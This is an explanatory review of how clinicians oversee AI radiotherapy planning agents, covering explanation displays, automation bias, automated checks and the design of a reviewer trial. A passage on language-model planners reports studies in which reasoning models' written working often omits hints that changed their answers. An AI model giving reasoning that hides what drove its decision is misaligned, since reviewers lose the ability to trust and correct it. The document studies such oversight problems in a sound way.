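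Participants who saw the inner workings of a simple version of the formula were better at guessing what it would predict, but less likely to correct its mistakes on the two odd apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartments themselves, so they added a note pointing out the unusual layout. With the note, the difference essentially disappeared. People who made their own estimate before seeing the formula were also better at correcting it.

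A planning screen would show three coloured curves, the name of a move and perhaps the share of the decision that came from the agent's memory. A line in the patient's notes about earlier radiotherapy would be the equivalent of the extra bathroom. The more reviewers have to decode on the screen, the less likely they are to think of the notes.

A future interface might add a written explanation to the heatmap. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment which suggests that explanations in words and pictures can reinforce each other's errors. Misleading visual cues often persuaded people more than wrong text did, and the two together could doubly mislead them, but people became more suspicious when the picture and the text disagreed. If a language model wrote its explanation from the heatmap, the two would rarely disagree.

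### When explanations did reduce over-reliance

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh effort when deciding whether to accept an AI's answer. They can solve the problem themselves, check the AI's answer or just accept it, which takes almost no effort. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier.

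Five studies with 731 participants tested this using mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and the AI's suggestion was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall somewhere when the AI was wrong. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares.

The drawn route made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes, where people could easily find the exit or trace the path. In the large ones, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate. Written directions (left, up, right and so on) contained the same information but didn't have this benefit, because following them through a large maze is tedious. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

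In a follow-up, the drawing turned blue after the point where the route crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. That is a very small group, and the display in effect showed them that the AI was wrong, which is possible only if software can already detect the error.

Fok and Weld propose a general rule that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. A drawn route allows this because checking a path is much quicker than finding one. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia also lets a person verify an answer about Einstein's birthplace. Highlighted words in a film review show what the AI looked at but not whether it judged the review correctly, because a review can praise the special effects and still be negative overall.

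They sorted 29 earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer, then looked at whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five experiments where people could check the answer. It did not do better in 21 of the other 24, including Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues' sepsis study. In the remaining three, the pair did better with the explanation, but also when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence score.

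The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations people could check, presumably knowing the results. The five successes also all involved mazes, trivia or other questions with definite answers, and people may work better with an AI on such questions for other reasons. The controlled maze experiments are better evidence, since only the explanation changed. They also show that an explanation people can check isn't enough, because the drawn route was just as correct in the small mazes but didn't help there.

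Cecil and colleagues' bars fit the rule. A recruiter could use them to see whether the AI's verdict matched its own assessment of each criterion. But the recruiter still had to read the résumé to find out whether the candidate met a criterion.

### What a clinician can check in a plan

Checking whether a treatment plan meets its dose limits is easier than checking most medical decisions, much like checking whether a route drawn through a maze reaches the exit. The treatment planning system calculates the dose, so a clinician can read the answer off the dose-volume curves in seconds, and software can do it faster. The agent's reasons don't make this check any quicker.

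Checking that a plan is acceptable doesn't show whether a better one was possible. Fok and Weld consider a version of the maze with several exits, where the task is to find the nearest. They predict that drawing the route to the AI's chosen exit wouldn't help, because it doesn't show the other routes, but that drawing the shortest route to every exit would. Seeing one acceptable plan is like seeing one route. Some patients in RTOG-0126 had plans with avoidable risk, which their doctors presumably found acceptable. To judge whether the rectum could have received less dose, a clinician needs to see other plans for the same patient, which a one-pass planner could supply in seconds.

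Single steps are hard to verify even though the TPS shows the result of each one. As the 16-step prostate case showed, whether a step was good depends partly on later steps, and neither the heatmap nor the new curves can show those.

Clinicians cannot tell some things from the calculated dose, such as whether the margin was right or whether the standard limits suit the patient. If the plan is wrong in one of these ways, checking the dose can falsely reassure them.

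Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, it matters little whether an explanation is faithful to the model. By that reasoning, a display that coloured the parts of each curve that break a limit would serve a reviewer better than integrated gradients, although it would explain nothing about the agent. They think explanations of a model's reasoning are more useful to developers and auditors. Abrar and colleagues used their heatmaps in a similar way, to compare six versions of the agent.

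### Rejecting sound advice

Under-reliance, or rejecting right advice, gets less attention but is common. In Cecil and colleagues' last three experiments, people decided wrongly 22% to 23% of the time after receiving right advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants scored 37.0% on a hard task alone and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, though they were told the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Many must have rejected answers they would have done better to accept. Explanations didn't correct this. Participants scored 48.8% after seeing them, yet their confidence rose over the course of the task.

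An explanation can also cause under-reliance if the AI is right but its reasons look odd. For example, the agent tends to lower the rectum's weight to help the PTV and bladder, which may look wrong to a clinician even when it is right. A clinician who rejects the move still has to find a better one, so the explanation saves no work.

When an agent is nearly always right, reviewing its steps carefully can produce more mistakes than accepting them all. If 10 of 1,000 steps are unreasonable, a reviewer who correctly judges 95% of both the unreasonable and the sound steps will stop nine or ten unreasonable steps, but also about 50 sound ones. Someone who accepts everything makes only ten mistakes. Careful review is still the better choice if letting an unreasonable step through does more than about five times as much harm as blocking a sound one. That threshold would be about 35 times at the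 rates in the simulated intensive-care ward, where doctors stopped 83% of unsafe and 29% of safe recommendations.

Whether blocking a sound move or accepting a bad one does more harm depends on the step. Blocking a sound move usually wastes some time, and a bad move that spoils the curves is easy to reverse once the TPS has recalculated them. A bad move that leaves every curve within its limits can do more harm, because the agent may build the rest of the plan on it and the final check may not detect it.

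## What else helps a reviewer catch a bad plan?

Some faults never show on a dose curve, and many of them are in the plan before the agent starts. Examples are a 3 mm margin and a standard rectum limit for a man who has already had pelvic radiotherapy. These faults are easiest to stop at the form where someone enters the margin and the limits.

### Preventing errors at data entry

Any clinical user can fill in the request form for the Radiation Planning Assistant (RPA), and a user with an oncologist's rights then approves it. Each numerical field accepts only a permitted range of values. A range can stop large errors, such as a margin of 60 mm instead of 6 mm, but it has to allow the unusual values that some patients need. In the margin experiment, Court and colleagues entered 3 mm and 66 gray, and the form accepted both.

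Afterwards, the participants discussed what might work better and made six proposals. Court and colleagues list them roughly in order of likely effect and say further work is needed to establish how effective they are.

| Proposal, most promising first | What it would do about a 3 mm margin | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Default margins for each clinic | Fill in the usual margin, so nobody has to type it | A patient who needs an unusual margin may get the usual one |
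| An alert when a user changes a default | Warn the user while the entry is easy to correct | Users click through alerts that appear too often |
| A checklist of high-risk items | Remind the reviewer to look at the margin | The reviewer still has to measure it |
| Automated verification in the clinic's own planning system | Compare the margin with the rule | Two systems draw the same margin slightly differently |
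| Training that sets expectations | Teach users that margin errors are a high risk and hard to see | People forget, and some never attend |
| Warnings in the user guide | Give the same information in writing | Many users don't read the guide |

The order reflects a common view among medical device designers that changing a device prevents more errors than training or warning its users. But an alert reaches only the person filling in the form, who may be sure that the wrong value is right, so the reviewer should also see how the value compares with the clinic's rule. Software can make this comparison without analysing geometry, because the margin is entered as a number. The comparison would have to appear where reviewers already look, perhaps next to the dose limits, because the margin labels in the structure names had little effect.

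Planning software can also stop automatically when it detects a problem. *An institutional experience of a scripting-driven automation of the emergent palliative radiotherapy workflow* describes a script for urgent treatments that runs in separate steps. The user starts each step and can check the scan, the prescription and the outlines before moving on. The script halts if required data are missing or inconsistent, for example if the machine can't deliver the prescribed beam energy. Unlike the pauses between steps, these halts don't depend on anyone's attention. The therapist who pointed out every faulty scan also had a pause, but still approved them all.

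### Automated checks of the plan

Semeniuk and Wroe built a chart-checking program that runs in about ten seconds. It compares the plan with the clinic's treatment records, compares the plan's dose goals with a template for that part of the body, and marks each item green or red. If the doctor's prescription in the records was 60 gray and the plan had a mistyped 66, the program would mark the dose red. It also looks for gaps in outlines, the fault that every physicist missed in Nealon and colleagues' test.

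It leaves people to check other things, including whether the planner used the right scan, how good the outlines are, whether the plan reflects the doctor's intent and what treatment the patient has had before. Reviewers are not reliable on these either. Nobody noticed the wrong CT scan in the mock charts that Gopan and colleagues built. Semeniuk and Wroe found an error in the doctor's written directive in 6.3% of plans before the physics check, and 72% of those errors were missing notes on earlier radiotherapy. At that rate, about one plan in 22 reaches the physicist without a note on earlier radiotherapy, which can make the standard limits unsafe.

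A program finds only the errors it was written to look for. In October 2024, Semeniuk and Wroe added a check that the scheduled imaging matched the prescription, and the share of plans with at least one error rose from about 25% to about 55%, presumably because planners had been making these errors all along. Semeniuk and Wroe also suspect that trainees who have the tool from their first day may never learn to check a plan without it.

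The evidence that such tools improve care is fairly encouraging. *Automated contouring, treatment planning, and quality assurance for total marrow lymphoid irradiation* reports that an earlier plan checker significantly reduced planning errors during testing and early clinical use and made physicists' checks more efficient. The hospital still uses it and updates it as procedures change.

### Requests that no plan can meet

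Simple arithmetic can also show that a set of dose goals is impossible. Suppose the man's PTV has a volume of 137 cubic centimetres and his rectum 70. The TPS may leave 5% of the PTV, about 7 cubic centimetres, below the prescribed dose. The limit for the top dose level allows 20% of the rectum, or 14 cubic centimetres, to exceed 94.3% of the prescription. If the two structures share more than about 21 cubic centimetres, no plan can meet both goals, and an oncologist has to decide which one to relax.

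Nusrat and Thind (2026), in *OpenGray*, used this kind of proof to build planning tasks with known answers from 30 head-and-neck cases. In one patient, the target and the jawbone shared 631 voxels (the small cubes into which software divides the body), but the goals could all be met only if they shared at most 289. When the goals were impossible to meet, the right decision was to stop and ask for a review. The researchers compared a rule-based planning script, the same script with arithmetic checks run first, and two systems that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The table shows how often each made the right decision.

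| Planner | Goal for an organ missing from the case | Two goals that contradict each other as written | Goals that conflict because of the anatomy | Difficult but achievable goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script alone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Script with arithmetic checks | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Language model screens the request, script plans | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Language model does all the planning | 100% | 97% | 25% | 100% |

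The language model caught nearly every conflict evident from the request's text but missed most of those that required calculation, although the case summary contained the necessary numbers. Only ten patients had an anatomical conflict, so the 50% and 25% figures are rough. The researchers also wrote the arithmetic checks for these specific conflicts, so the checks would not catch a kind that nobody had anticipated.

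In the last column, any submitted plan counted as a right decision, whatever its dose. About 24% of those plans missed a mandatory goal that a stored plan for the same patient had met. Giving the script more computing time didn't help, because the problem was its settings. The planners listed the goals they had missed, but their lists for impossible requests looked the same. A reviewer who reads "target coverage not met" can't tell whether the anatomy makes the goal impossible or the agent planned badly. The arithmetic can show that some requests are impossible, and a second plan that meets the goals shows that the first was badly planned.

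### Displays that a reviewer can check

Explanations seem to help most when people can use them to verify an answer, as with the route drawn through the maze. In planning, the nearest equivalent is to show the dose with and without the agent's move. A what-if display would have the TPS solve the problem twice, once with the agent's move and once with a move the clinician chooses, and overlay the two sets of curves. If the agent proposed cutting the rectum's weight, the clinician could see whether the PTV improved and how much rectum sparing was lost.

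This would expose a move that does immediate harm, but some moves help or harm the plan only several steps later. The software could let the agent continue from each branch to a finished plan. For a 16-step plan, replacing each step in turn and finishing the run would take 136 extra solutions (16 for the first step, 15 for the second and so on), if each new run were as long as the old one. A small laboratory TPS could manage that, but it would be slow on a clinical system. The one-pass planner that Arberet and colleagues built could supply a complete alternative in about a second. Neither kind of comparison would reveal a 3 mm margin, because both plans would share it.

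Showing the dose on the CT slices lets a reviewer see whether a hot spot is against the rectal wall, which a DVH can't show. Planning systems already display these slices, and the reviewer only has to scroll through them. *Illuminating the Black-Box*, a 2025 meeting abstract by Gao, Friedes and colleagues, describes a network trained to predict whether a doctor would approve a lung plan and to mark the dose regions behind a rejection. Its output is also a heatmap, but it marks places in the body, which an oncologist can inspect directly.

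The network was right about 86% of the time, with a sensitivity of 0.93 and a specificity of 0.79. The abstract doesn't specify whether sensitivity refers to spotting good plans or bad ones, so the network would either miss 7% of the plans the doctor would reject and wrongly flag 21% of the acceptable ones, or the reverse. It had also learned the preferences of a single physician, from only 56 patients. Its accuracy on ten of a colleague's patients was a respectable 83%, and some of its errors there may reflect the two doctors' different preferences.

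An interface could also show how certain the AI is. In *Toward a human-centric co-design methodology*, Heising, Verhaegen and colleagues (2025) worked with clinical staff and a company for five days to design a screen meant to help physicists catch errors during treatment. The team wanted it to include a certainty measure, explanations, a way to give feedback and a decision aid. Expert users liked the prototype, but the study doesn't report how many errors they caught with it.

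The probability that the prostate agent gives its chosen move is unlikely to help reviewers much as a measure of certainty, because the best-trained versions nearly always gave one move a high probability. It also can't reflect anything missing from the agent's input, so the agent would be just as certain about the man with earlier pelvic radiotherapy as about anyone else.

### Offering several acceptable options

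A planner could offer a short list of nearly equivalent moves instead of one recommendation, and the clinician would choose using knowledge that the agent lacks. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, worked out how to decide what belongs on such a list. They start from the best total reward that an agent could expect from the patient's current state, V(best), and a margin ζ that the designer chooses. The list must satisfy this condition in every state:

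V(list) ≥ (1 − ζ) × V(best)

With ζ = 0.1, the clinician can choose any option on the lists and still expect at least 90% of the best result. The margin is a proportion because a fixed loss that a fairly healthy patient could tolerate might be devastating for a very sick one.

If a planner lists every move worth at least 90% of the best one, the losses can compound over several steps. Moves are normally valued on the assumption that every later choice will be the best available, but the clinician will choose from a list at each later step too. In an invented treatment with five steps and a reward only at the end, picking a 90% option every time leaves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the best result. Tang and colleagues therefore value each move as if the clinician will pick the worst option on every later list, and keep it only if it still meets the threshold.

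They proved that the method works if the patient can never return to an earlier state and no reward is negative. A planning agent can break both assumptions. It can return to nearly the same plan by raising a weight and later lowering it, and its reward is negative whenever the score falls. The method might still work, since the researchers also tried it on problems the proof doesn't cover and found meaningful near-equivalent treatments in sepsis records.

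It is unclear whether doctors would choose well from the list. In the largest sepsis experiment, by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, physicians who saw two or three options did about as well as those with no advice. Option lists may suit treatment planning better, because the clinician could compare finished dose distributions instead of drug names. A list would help with a debatable trade-off between the bladder and the rectum, but it would do little about wrong limits, since every option would be judged by the same limits.

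### Changing how the reviewer decides

Reviewers could commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's. In the apartment experiments, this helped people correct the formula's mistakes. The neurosurgeons also answered first, but they still abandoned some right answers when the AI was wrong. The doctors in the simulated ward committed first too, but that experiment had no comparison group that skipped the step.

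In treatment planning, committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's makes most sense for the whole plan. For the man with earlier pelvic radiotherapy, an oncologist could write down the stricter rectum limit in a minute or two, and software could then flag a plan that meets only the standard limit. Choosing a move at each of the 16 steps before seeing the agent's would be close to planning by hand.

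Another approach is to present the arguments both for and against the AI's proposal. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, both studies in which explanations improved safety used this approach or similar past cases. Ud Din and colleagues also found that explanations based on examples or familiar concepts were associated with better results in several studies, including on automation bias, while heatmaps were linked more often to clinicians' opinions of the AI. These are associations across small studies, so they justify testing such explanations more than buying a tool that uses them.

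Software could use the dose curves to list arguments for and against a planning move, without consulting the agent. For a cut to the rectum's weight, the argument for might be "the PTV hot spot should shrink" and the argument against "the rectum still breaks two limits". Plans for earlier patients with similar anatomy could serve as the past cases, and could show that a passing plan is worse than it needed to be. Wrong counter-arguments can do harm, though, as the mistaken warnings did in the sepsis experiment.

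Making it easy to ask a colleague could also help, since the ward doctors often wanted a second opinion when the advice was unsafe. But they also asked for one after 36% of safe recommendations. At that rate, a reviewer would interrupt a colleague about six times during a 16-step plan, so second opinions are more practical for finished plans.

Reviewers tend to resist safeguards that slow them down, even effective ones. The physicists found more errors with the 90-item RPA checklist, but most of those who gave feedback called it too long. The 18-item version is probably a better model for other safeguards, since it covers only errors the planner is known to make.

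### The written reasoning of language-model planners

A language-model planner can explain itself in sentences, which are easier to read than a coloured curve. *Automated stereotactic radiosurgery planning using a human-in-the-loop reasoning large language model agent* (Nusrat, Francisco and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a route to transparent planning. Its agent, SAGE, plans radiosurgery, which treats a brain tumour with one large dose of radiation. SAGE makes up to ten attempts, each time reading the current dose values and changing the priorities of the goals before the planning system recalculates the dose. A physicist then accepts the plan or sends it back.

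The researchers planned 41 past cases with an ordinary language model and again with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that writes out its steps at length before answering. QwQ-32B's plans were comparable to the clinical ones on the main measures. The researchers propose that human planners review these written steps, file them with the quality records and consult them if a patient is harmed.

To show that the working contained real deliberation, the researchers counted phrases with a script and checked a tenth of the results by hand. They counted words such as "balance" and "at the cost of" as weighing trade-offs, and found 609 instances for QwQ-32B and 7 for the ordinary model. The difference is mostly because QwQ-32B was trained to write out its working. The study didn't test whether reading the working helps anyone find a bad plan.

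The best evidence that it can help comes from Nusrat and Thind's audit of the logs of 39 later SAGE runs. In 35 runs, the plan met every goal. In the other four, one goal failed on all ten attempts. SAGE correctly identified the failing goals in all 88 of its replies, but its instructions gave it no way to stop or ask for help.

One set of instructions told SAGE to write "not feasible with priorities" if the maximum target dose still failed after four attempts. The dose failed ten times, but SAGE never wrote the phrase. Its working shows that at attempt 7 it counted only three attempts and decided to wait, because it could see only its three most recent attempts and not the attempt number. A heatmap would be unlikely to have revealed this. Ordinary software could fix the problem by counting the attempts and calling a physicist.

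But a model's written reasoning doesn't always show what drove its decision. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models, including QwQ-32B, on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a hint changed QwQ-32B's answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint only 56.3% of the time, the second-lowest rate of the 12. A different way of classifying the same responses gave 66.5%.

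Across all the models, the lowest rate, 35.5%, was for hints claiming that the model had already given that answer in an earlier conversation. This is a concern for a planner that sees its own previous attempts at every step, although a false claim in an exam question is quite different from a real planning history. By a rough keyword count, the final answers mentioned the hints about 29% of the time, compared with 88% for the working, so a reviewer should read the working as well as the final summary.

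Results on medical questions are similar. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, blanked out one stated reasoning step at a time and asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro again. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps. The other 90% weren't necessarily invented, since some may have been redundant. The same models followed a wrong hint 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude did in about half of the cases.

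A good plan isn't evidence that the AI's explanation reflects how it reached the plan, either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that, across 150 medical exam questions, correct answers often had less faithful explanations than wrong ones. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate these models.

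SAGE's 88 correct replies show that it read its inputs accurately, which is easier than explaining why it chose a priority of 35 rather than 50. A developer could test an explanation by changing the input it cites. If SAGE's stated reason for raising the target's priority is that coverage is only 82%, the developer can give it the same case with coverage at 96% and see whether it still raises the priority. The test takes one more query and no new dose calculation.

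### Inspecting an agent before release

Heatmaps suit development better than a busy clinic, because developers have hours to study a strange decision and a false alarm does little harm. Abrar and colleagues averaged their heatmaps over 78 plans to see how the agent's reasons for cutting the rectum's weight changed with training. An average can reveal a pattern that no single plan would, such as an agent that lowers the rectum threshold mainly in response to the PTV. The developer can then edit the PTV curve to check whether the pattern is real.

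In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) offer a way to choose which decisions to review closely. They rebuilt a well-known sepsis agent and looked for treatment far more aggressive than doctors normally give and for predicted outcomes that seemed too good. They then simulated what the agent predicted would happen to the flagged patients and compared it with the medical record.

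One patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors usually gave patients in her state about 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours and no vasopressor. The agent recommended 848 millilitres and a substantial vasopressor dose, which doctors had chosen only 6 times in 632. In some simulations, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving the drug, which is clinically implausible. Ji and colleagues traced such problems to small samples and a bias towards discharge in the data preparation.

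Both warning signs also apply to planning. Developers could start with the heatmaps for moves that human planners almost never make. They could also review plans that score suspiciously well, which might catch problems the heatmaps miss. A prostate plan with a 3 mm margin would tend to be among these high-scoring plans, because the smaller target makes the bladder and rectum easier to spare.

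## How should a heatmap interface be tested before clinicians rely on it?

Experiments on AI advice in intensive care, medical imaging and hiring give little reason to expect a heatmap to help much, but none of them involved coloured dose curves or planning decisions. A direct test would need only the prostate agent, a small treatment planning system, some past patients and enough willing clinicians. Researchers would plant errors in some of the agent's plans, randomly assign each clinician to one version of the review screen, and count the errors each group caught.

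*From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (Bakir, Al Masri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in gynaecological cancers, recommends validating a system at several hospitals, then studying how clinicians work with it, then measuring its effect on care, and monitoring it after release. A simulated trial belongs early in the second stage, before any patient's treatment depends on the display.

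### Building the test cases

Each clinician could review 20 plans in two sessions, as in the margin experiment. Five of the plans would be faulty. For each plan, the software would replay the agent's run and pause at three or four moves, since pausing at all 16 steps of a run like the one in the earlier example would make the sessions too long. The clinician would accept or override each of these moves, then see the finished plan, including the dose on the CT slices, and approve or reject it.

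Nealon and colleagues offer a sensible way to choose errors for such a test. They used only errors that had happened before, scored above 3 out of 10 for severity and could be simulated. A DVH heatmap should be able to reveal some of the errors but not others.

| Seeded error | Could the coloured curves reveal it? | Where else a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cuts the rectum's weight although the rectum is over its limits | Yes, if the red is on the PTV and the failing rectum curve is pale | The plain curves and the name of the move |
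| The agent lowers the bladder threshold although only the rectum is over its limits | Yes, if the red is on the bladder curve | The plain curves and the name of the move |
| The agent repeatedly gives up rectum protection for target coverage | Perhaps, if a high rectum curve stays pale at every step | A second plan for the same patient |
| The PTV has a 3 mm margin where the clinic's rule is 6 mm | No | Measuring the margin |
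| The agent uses standard limits for a man who has had pelvic radiotherapy | No | The patient's notes |

The researchers would need an agent that really makes bad moves, because if they only wrote a bad move into the agent's log, the heatmap would explain a decision the agent never made. They could, for example, retrain the agent with the rectum limits left out of its reward, much as Jabbour and colleagues built deliberately biased models for reading chest X-rays.

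The 15 sound plans should be designed as carefully as the faulty ones. Some should include moves that look wrong but help, such as cutting the rectum's weight when its dose is well below the limit. Without them, the trial would miss the false alarms that a heatmap is most likely to cause. A panel of oncologists who aren't taking part should judge every case, and the researchers should drop any on which the panel disagrees. Festor and colleagues similarly piloted their patient scenarios with specialists outside the experiment.

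Reviewers who know that a quarter of the test plans are faulty will search harder than they would at work. Nealon and colleagues avoided this by telling reviewers about the errors only afterwards. Festor and colleagues also waited until the end to reveal that they had written the AI's advice themselves.

### Four versions of the screen

All four groups would see the same moves, curves and CT slices.

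| Group | What the reviewer gets in addition | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Plan alone | Nothing | Shows how many errors reviewers catch unaided |
| Heatmap | Curves coloured by the agent's real attributions | Compared with plan alone, shows the total effect of the display |
| Sham heatmap | Curves coloured by attributions from a scrambled network | Compared with the real heatmap, shows whether the information in the colours matters |
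| Checklist | A short list of errors typical of this planner | Shows whether the trial can detect an improvement, and whether a cheaper tool does as well |

The sham heatmap is included because colours could help for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as by making reviewers look longer at the curves. If real and sham heatmaps raised detection equally, a clinic could get the same benefit from colouring the parts of each curve that break a limit. If reviewers did worse with the sham than with no colours, that would suggest colours reassure people regardless of what the colours mean. Jacobs and colleagues' antidepressant study included a sentence with no real content for much the same purpose.

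To make a sham heatmap, the software would replace the learned weights in a copy of the agent with random numbers and calculate attributions from that copy, while the real agent kept choosing the moves. The colours would still reflect the shape of the DVH. However, the randomised copy would probably give all 18 moves similar probabilities whatever the input, so its attributions would add up to almost zero and the curves would be nearly colourless. The software would therefore have to rescale the sham's colours to the same range as the real heatmap's.

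The researchers should also check that superficial features, such as jagged bands of colour, don't reveal which heatmaps are shams. They could ask people with no radiotherapy training to sort the real heatmaps from the shams. These people couldn't judge whether the colours made clinical sense, so if they sorted the heatmaps well, they must have relied on such features.

The checklist group helps show whether the trial could have detected a benefit from heatmaps. Checklists raised error detection by about 20 percentage points in the study of physicists and residents reviewing automatic plans. If a checklist made no difference in this trial, the errors might be too easy or too hard to catch, or the trial too small, and a failure to find a benefit from heatmaps would be weak evidence that they don't help.

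Each reviewer should use only one version of the screen. The test would need fewer people if everyone tried all four, but a reviewer who had discovered a 3 mm margin with one screen would look for it with the next.

### What to measure

The main outcomes are sensitivity and specificity. A reviewer should be credited with catching an error only if they name the fault and act on it, by rejecting the plan or overriding the move. Someone who rejects the plan with the 3 mm margin because the bladder dose seems high has not found the error.

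Festor and colleagues asked doctors how far they agreed with the AI's doses and, separately, whether they would stop the AI from giving them, because a doctor can prefer a different dose without thinking the AI's dose is dangerous. A trial of AI treatment planning should ask both questions too. If it asked only about agreement, an oncologist who would have spared the bladder a little more would be counted as raising a false alarm.

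The heatmap probably won't help reviewers find the wrong margin or the standard limits, but the trial should include both because the heatmap could make reviewers worse at finding them. In *MDEF-AI*, Karraz and Shahin (2026) describe a related problem they call AI omission trust, in which clinicians take the absence of an alert as evidence that all is well. They argue that making clinicians commit to their own judgement first does not protect against this, because without an alert nothing prompts them to do so. They also expect incident reports to hide the harm, since the reports would show only that a clinician missed something. The idea is untested, but it predicts that reviewers with heatmaps in the planning trial would catch fewer wrong margins than reviewers with plain curves.

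Catching an error does little good if the reviewer's correction is poor. The TPS could replan with the correction, and the researchers could compare the result with the expert panel's plan:

repair = (faulty plan − corrected plan) ÷ (faulty plan − panel's plan)

Each term is the same measure of harm, such as the share of the rectum that receives 94.3% of the prescribed dose. If that share is 24% in the faulty plan, 18% after the correction and 15% in the panel's plan, the repair score is 6 ÷ 9, or about 0.67. A score of zero means the override left the harm unchanged, and a negative score means it increased the harm. The researchers would also need to check the target and bladder, because a reviewer can protect the rectum by underdosing the tumour.

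A similar formula measures how far advice shifts a clinician's decision. Festor and colleagues divided the change in a doctor's dose by the difference between the doctor's first dose and the AI's, so 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The score did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, which adds to the concern about doctors who reject advice but move towards it anyway. Using this score in the planning trial would require asking clinicians for their own setting first. That might itself improve detection, so the score should be measured in a separate session.

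The software should also record the time spent on each plan. If reviewers catch more errors with the heatmap but take twice as long, the extra time may be the cause. Comparing the heatmap with the sham heatmap also helps separate these effects, since reviewers would probably spend about as long on either one.

Trust ratings and stated usefulness can't replace any of these measures. The two residents who caught every error in the first version of Nealon and colleagues' request form both rated their confidence 4 out of 5. The two who missed half of the errors gave 4 and 5. The only physicist to catch any errors found half of them in the first round and rated their confidence 5. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a satisfied group of reviewers can include people who miss dangerous faults. Ratings are still useful for learning whether clinicians would tolerate the display.

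### Telling good advice from bad

A reviewer who rejects every plan has a sensitivity of 100% but doesn't help separate unreasonable plans from reasonable ones. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of a reviewer's ability to tell the two apart and their readiness to reject a plan.

Suppose that each piece of advice gives the reviewer some feeling of wrongness. Unsafe advice feels more wrong on average, but the feelings vary, so the two bell curves overlap. The reviewer stops any advice that feels more wrong than a certain threshold. The distance between the centres of the two curves, counted in standard deviations, is called d-prime (d′):

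d′ = z(share of unsafe advice stopped) − z(share of safe advice stopped)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. In the intensive-care simulation, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe and 29% of safe recommendations. The z values are 0.95 and −0.55, and the difference between them, d′, is about 1.5. Someone guessing would have a d′ of 0. A doctor with a d′ of 1.5 who saw one safe and one unsafe recommendation side by side would identify the unsafe one about 86% of the time.

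Keeping d′ at 1.5 and moving only the threshold shows what a stricter reviewer would gain and lose.

| Reviewer | Unsafe advice stopped | Safe advice stopped | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 59% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Doctors in the simulation | 83% | 29% | 1.5 |
| Stricter | 95% | 55% | 1.5 |
| Better at telling them apart | 95% | 29% | 2.2 |

The last two reviewers both stop 95% of the unsafe advice, but only the last has become better at recognising it. A heatmap that produced the results in the third row would have made clinicians more suspicious of all advice. That could still be worthwhile if missed errors did serious harm, but a clinic could get the same result by telling reviewers to be stricter.

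The d′ of 1.5 is uncertain. With 76 unsafe and 152 safe recommendations, the plausible range is about 1.1 to 1.9, and slightly wider once we allow for each doctor having judged six patients. In their abstract, Festor and colleagues compare 92% of unsafe recommendations with 29% of safe ones, which would give a d′ of almost 2.0. But the 92% includes requests for a second opinion and the 29% does not. Doctors asked for help after 36% of safe recommendations, so they stopped or queried between 36% and 65% of the safe advice. That gives a d′ between 1.0 and 1.8, which is not clearly better than 1.5.

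D-prime also differs among the three physicists in the margin experiment who caught every wrong margin but flagged many correct ones. The formula breaks down when the catch rate is 100%, so analysts often add 0.5 to each count of flagged cases and 1 to each total. With that adjustment, the three had d′ values of about 0.2, 0.8 and 1.6. One physicist was barely better than chance and another was about as good as the intensive-care doctors, but four wrong margins are far too few to measure anyone's ability precisely.

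### How many reviewers the trial needs

A reasonable target is a rise in detection from 68% to 88%, the physicists' improvement with the checklist. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and accept a 5% risk of a false positive. The number of error readings needed in each group, with one reading meaning one reviewer meeting one error, is then:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.68 × 0.32 + 0.88 × 0.12) ÷ (0.88 − 0.68)² ≈ 64

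The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the improvement.

This would be enough if the readings were independent, but one person's readings tend to be alike, so five of them give less information than five from different people. The intraclass correlation measures this likeness, from 0 (no more alike than readings from different people) to 1 (identical). With five errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.4 times as many readings. That is about 90 readings per group, which requires 18 reviewers in each group and 72 across all four.

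The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| What the trial assumes | Reviewers per group | Reviewers in total |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from 68% to 88%, five errors each, correlation 0.1 | 18 | 72 |
| The same, but only three of the five errors count | 26 | 104 |
| The same as the first row, but correlation 0.3 | 29 | 116 |
| Rise from 68% to 78%, five errors each, correlation 0.1 | 86 | 344 |

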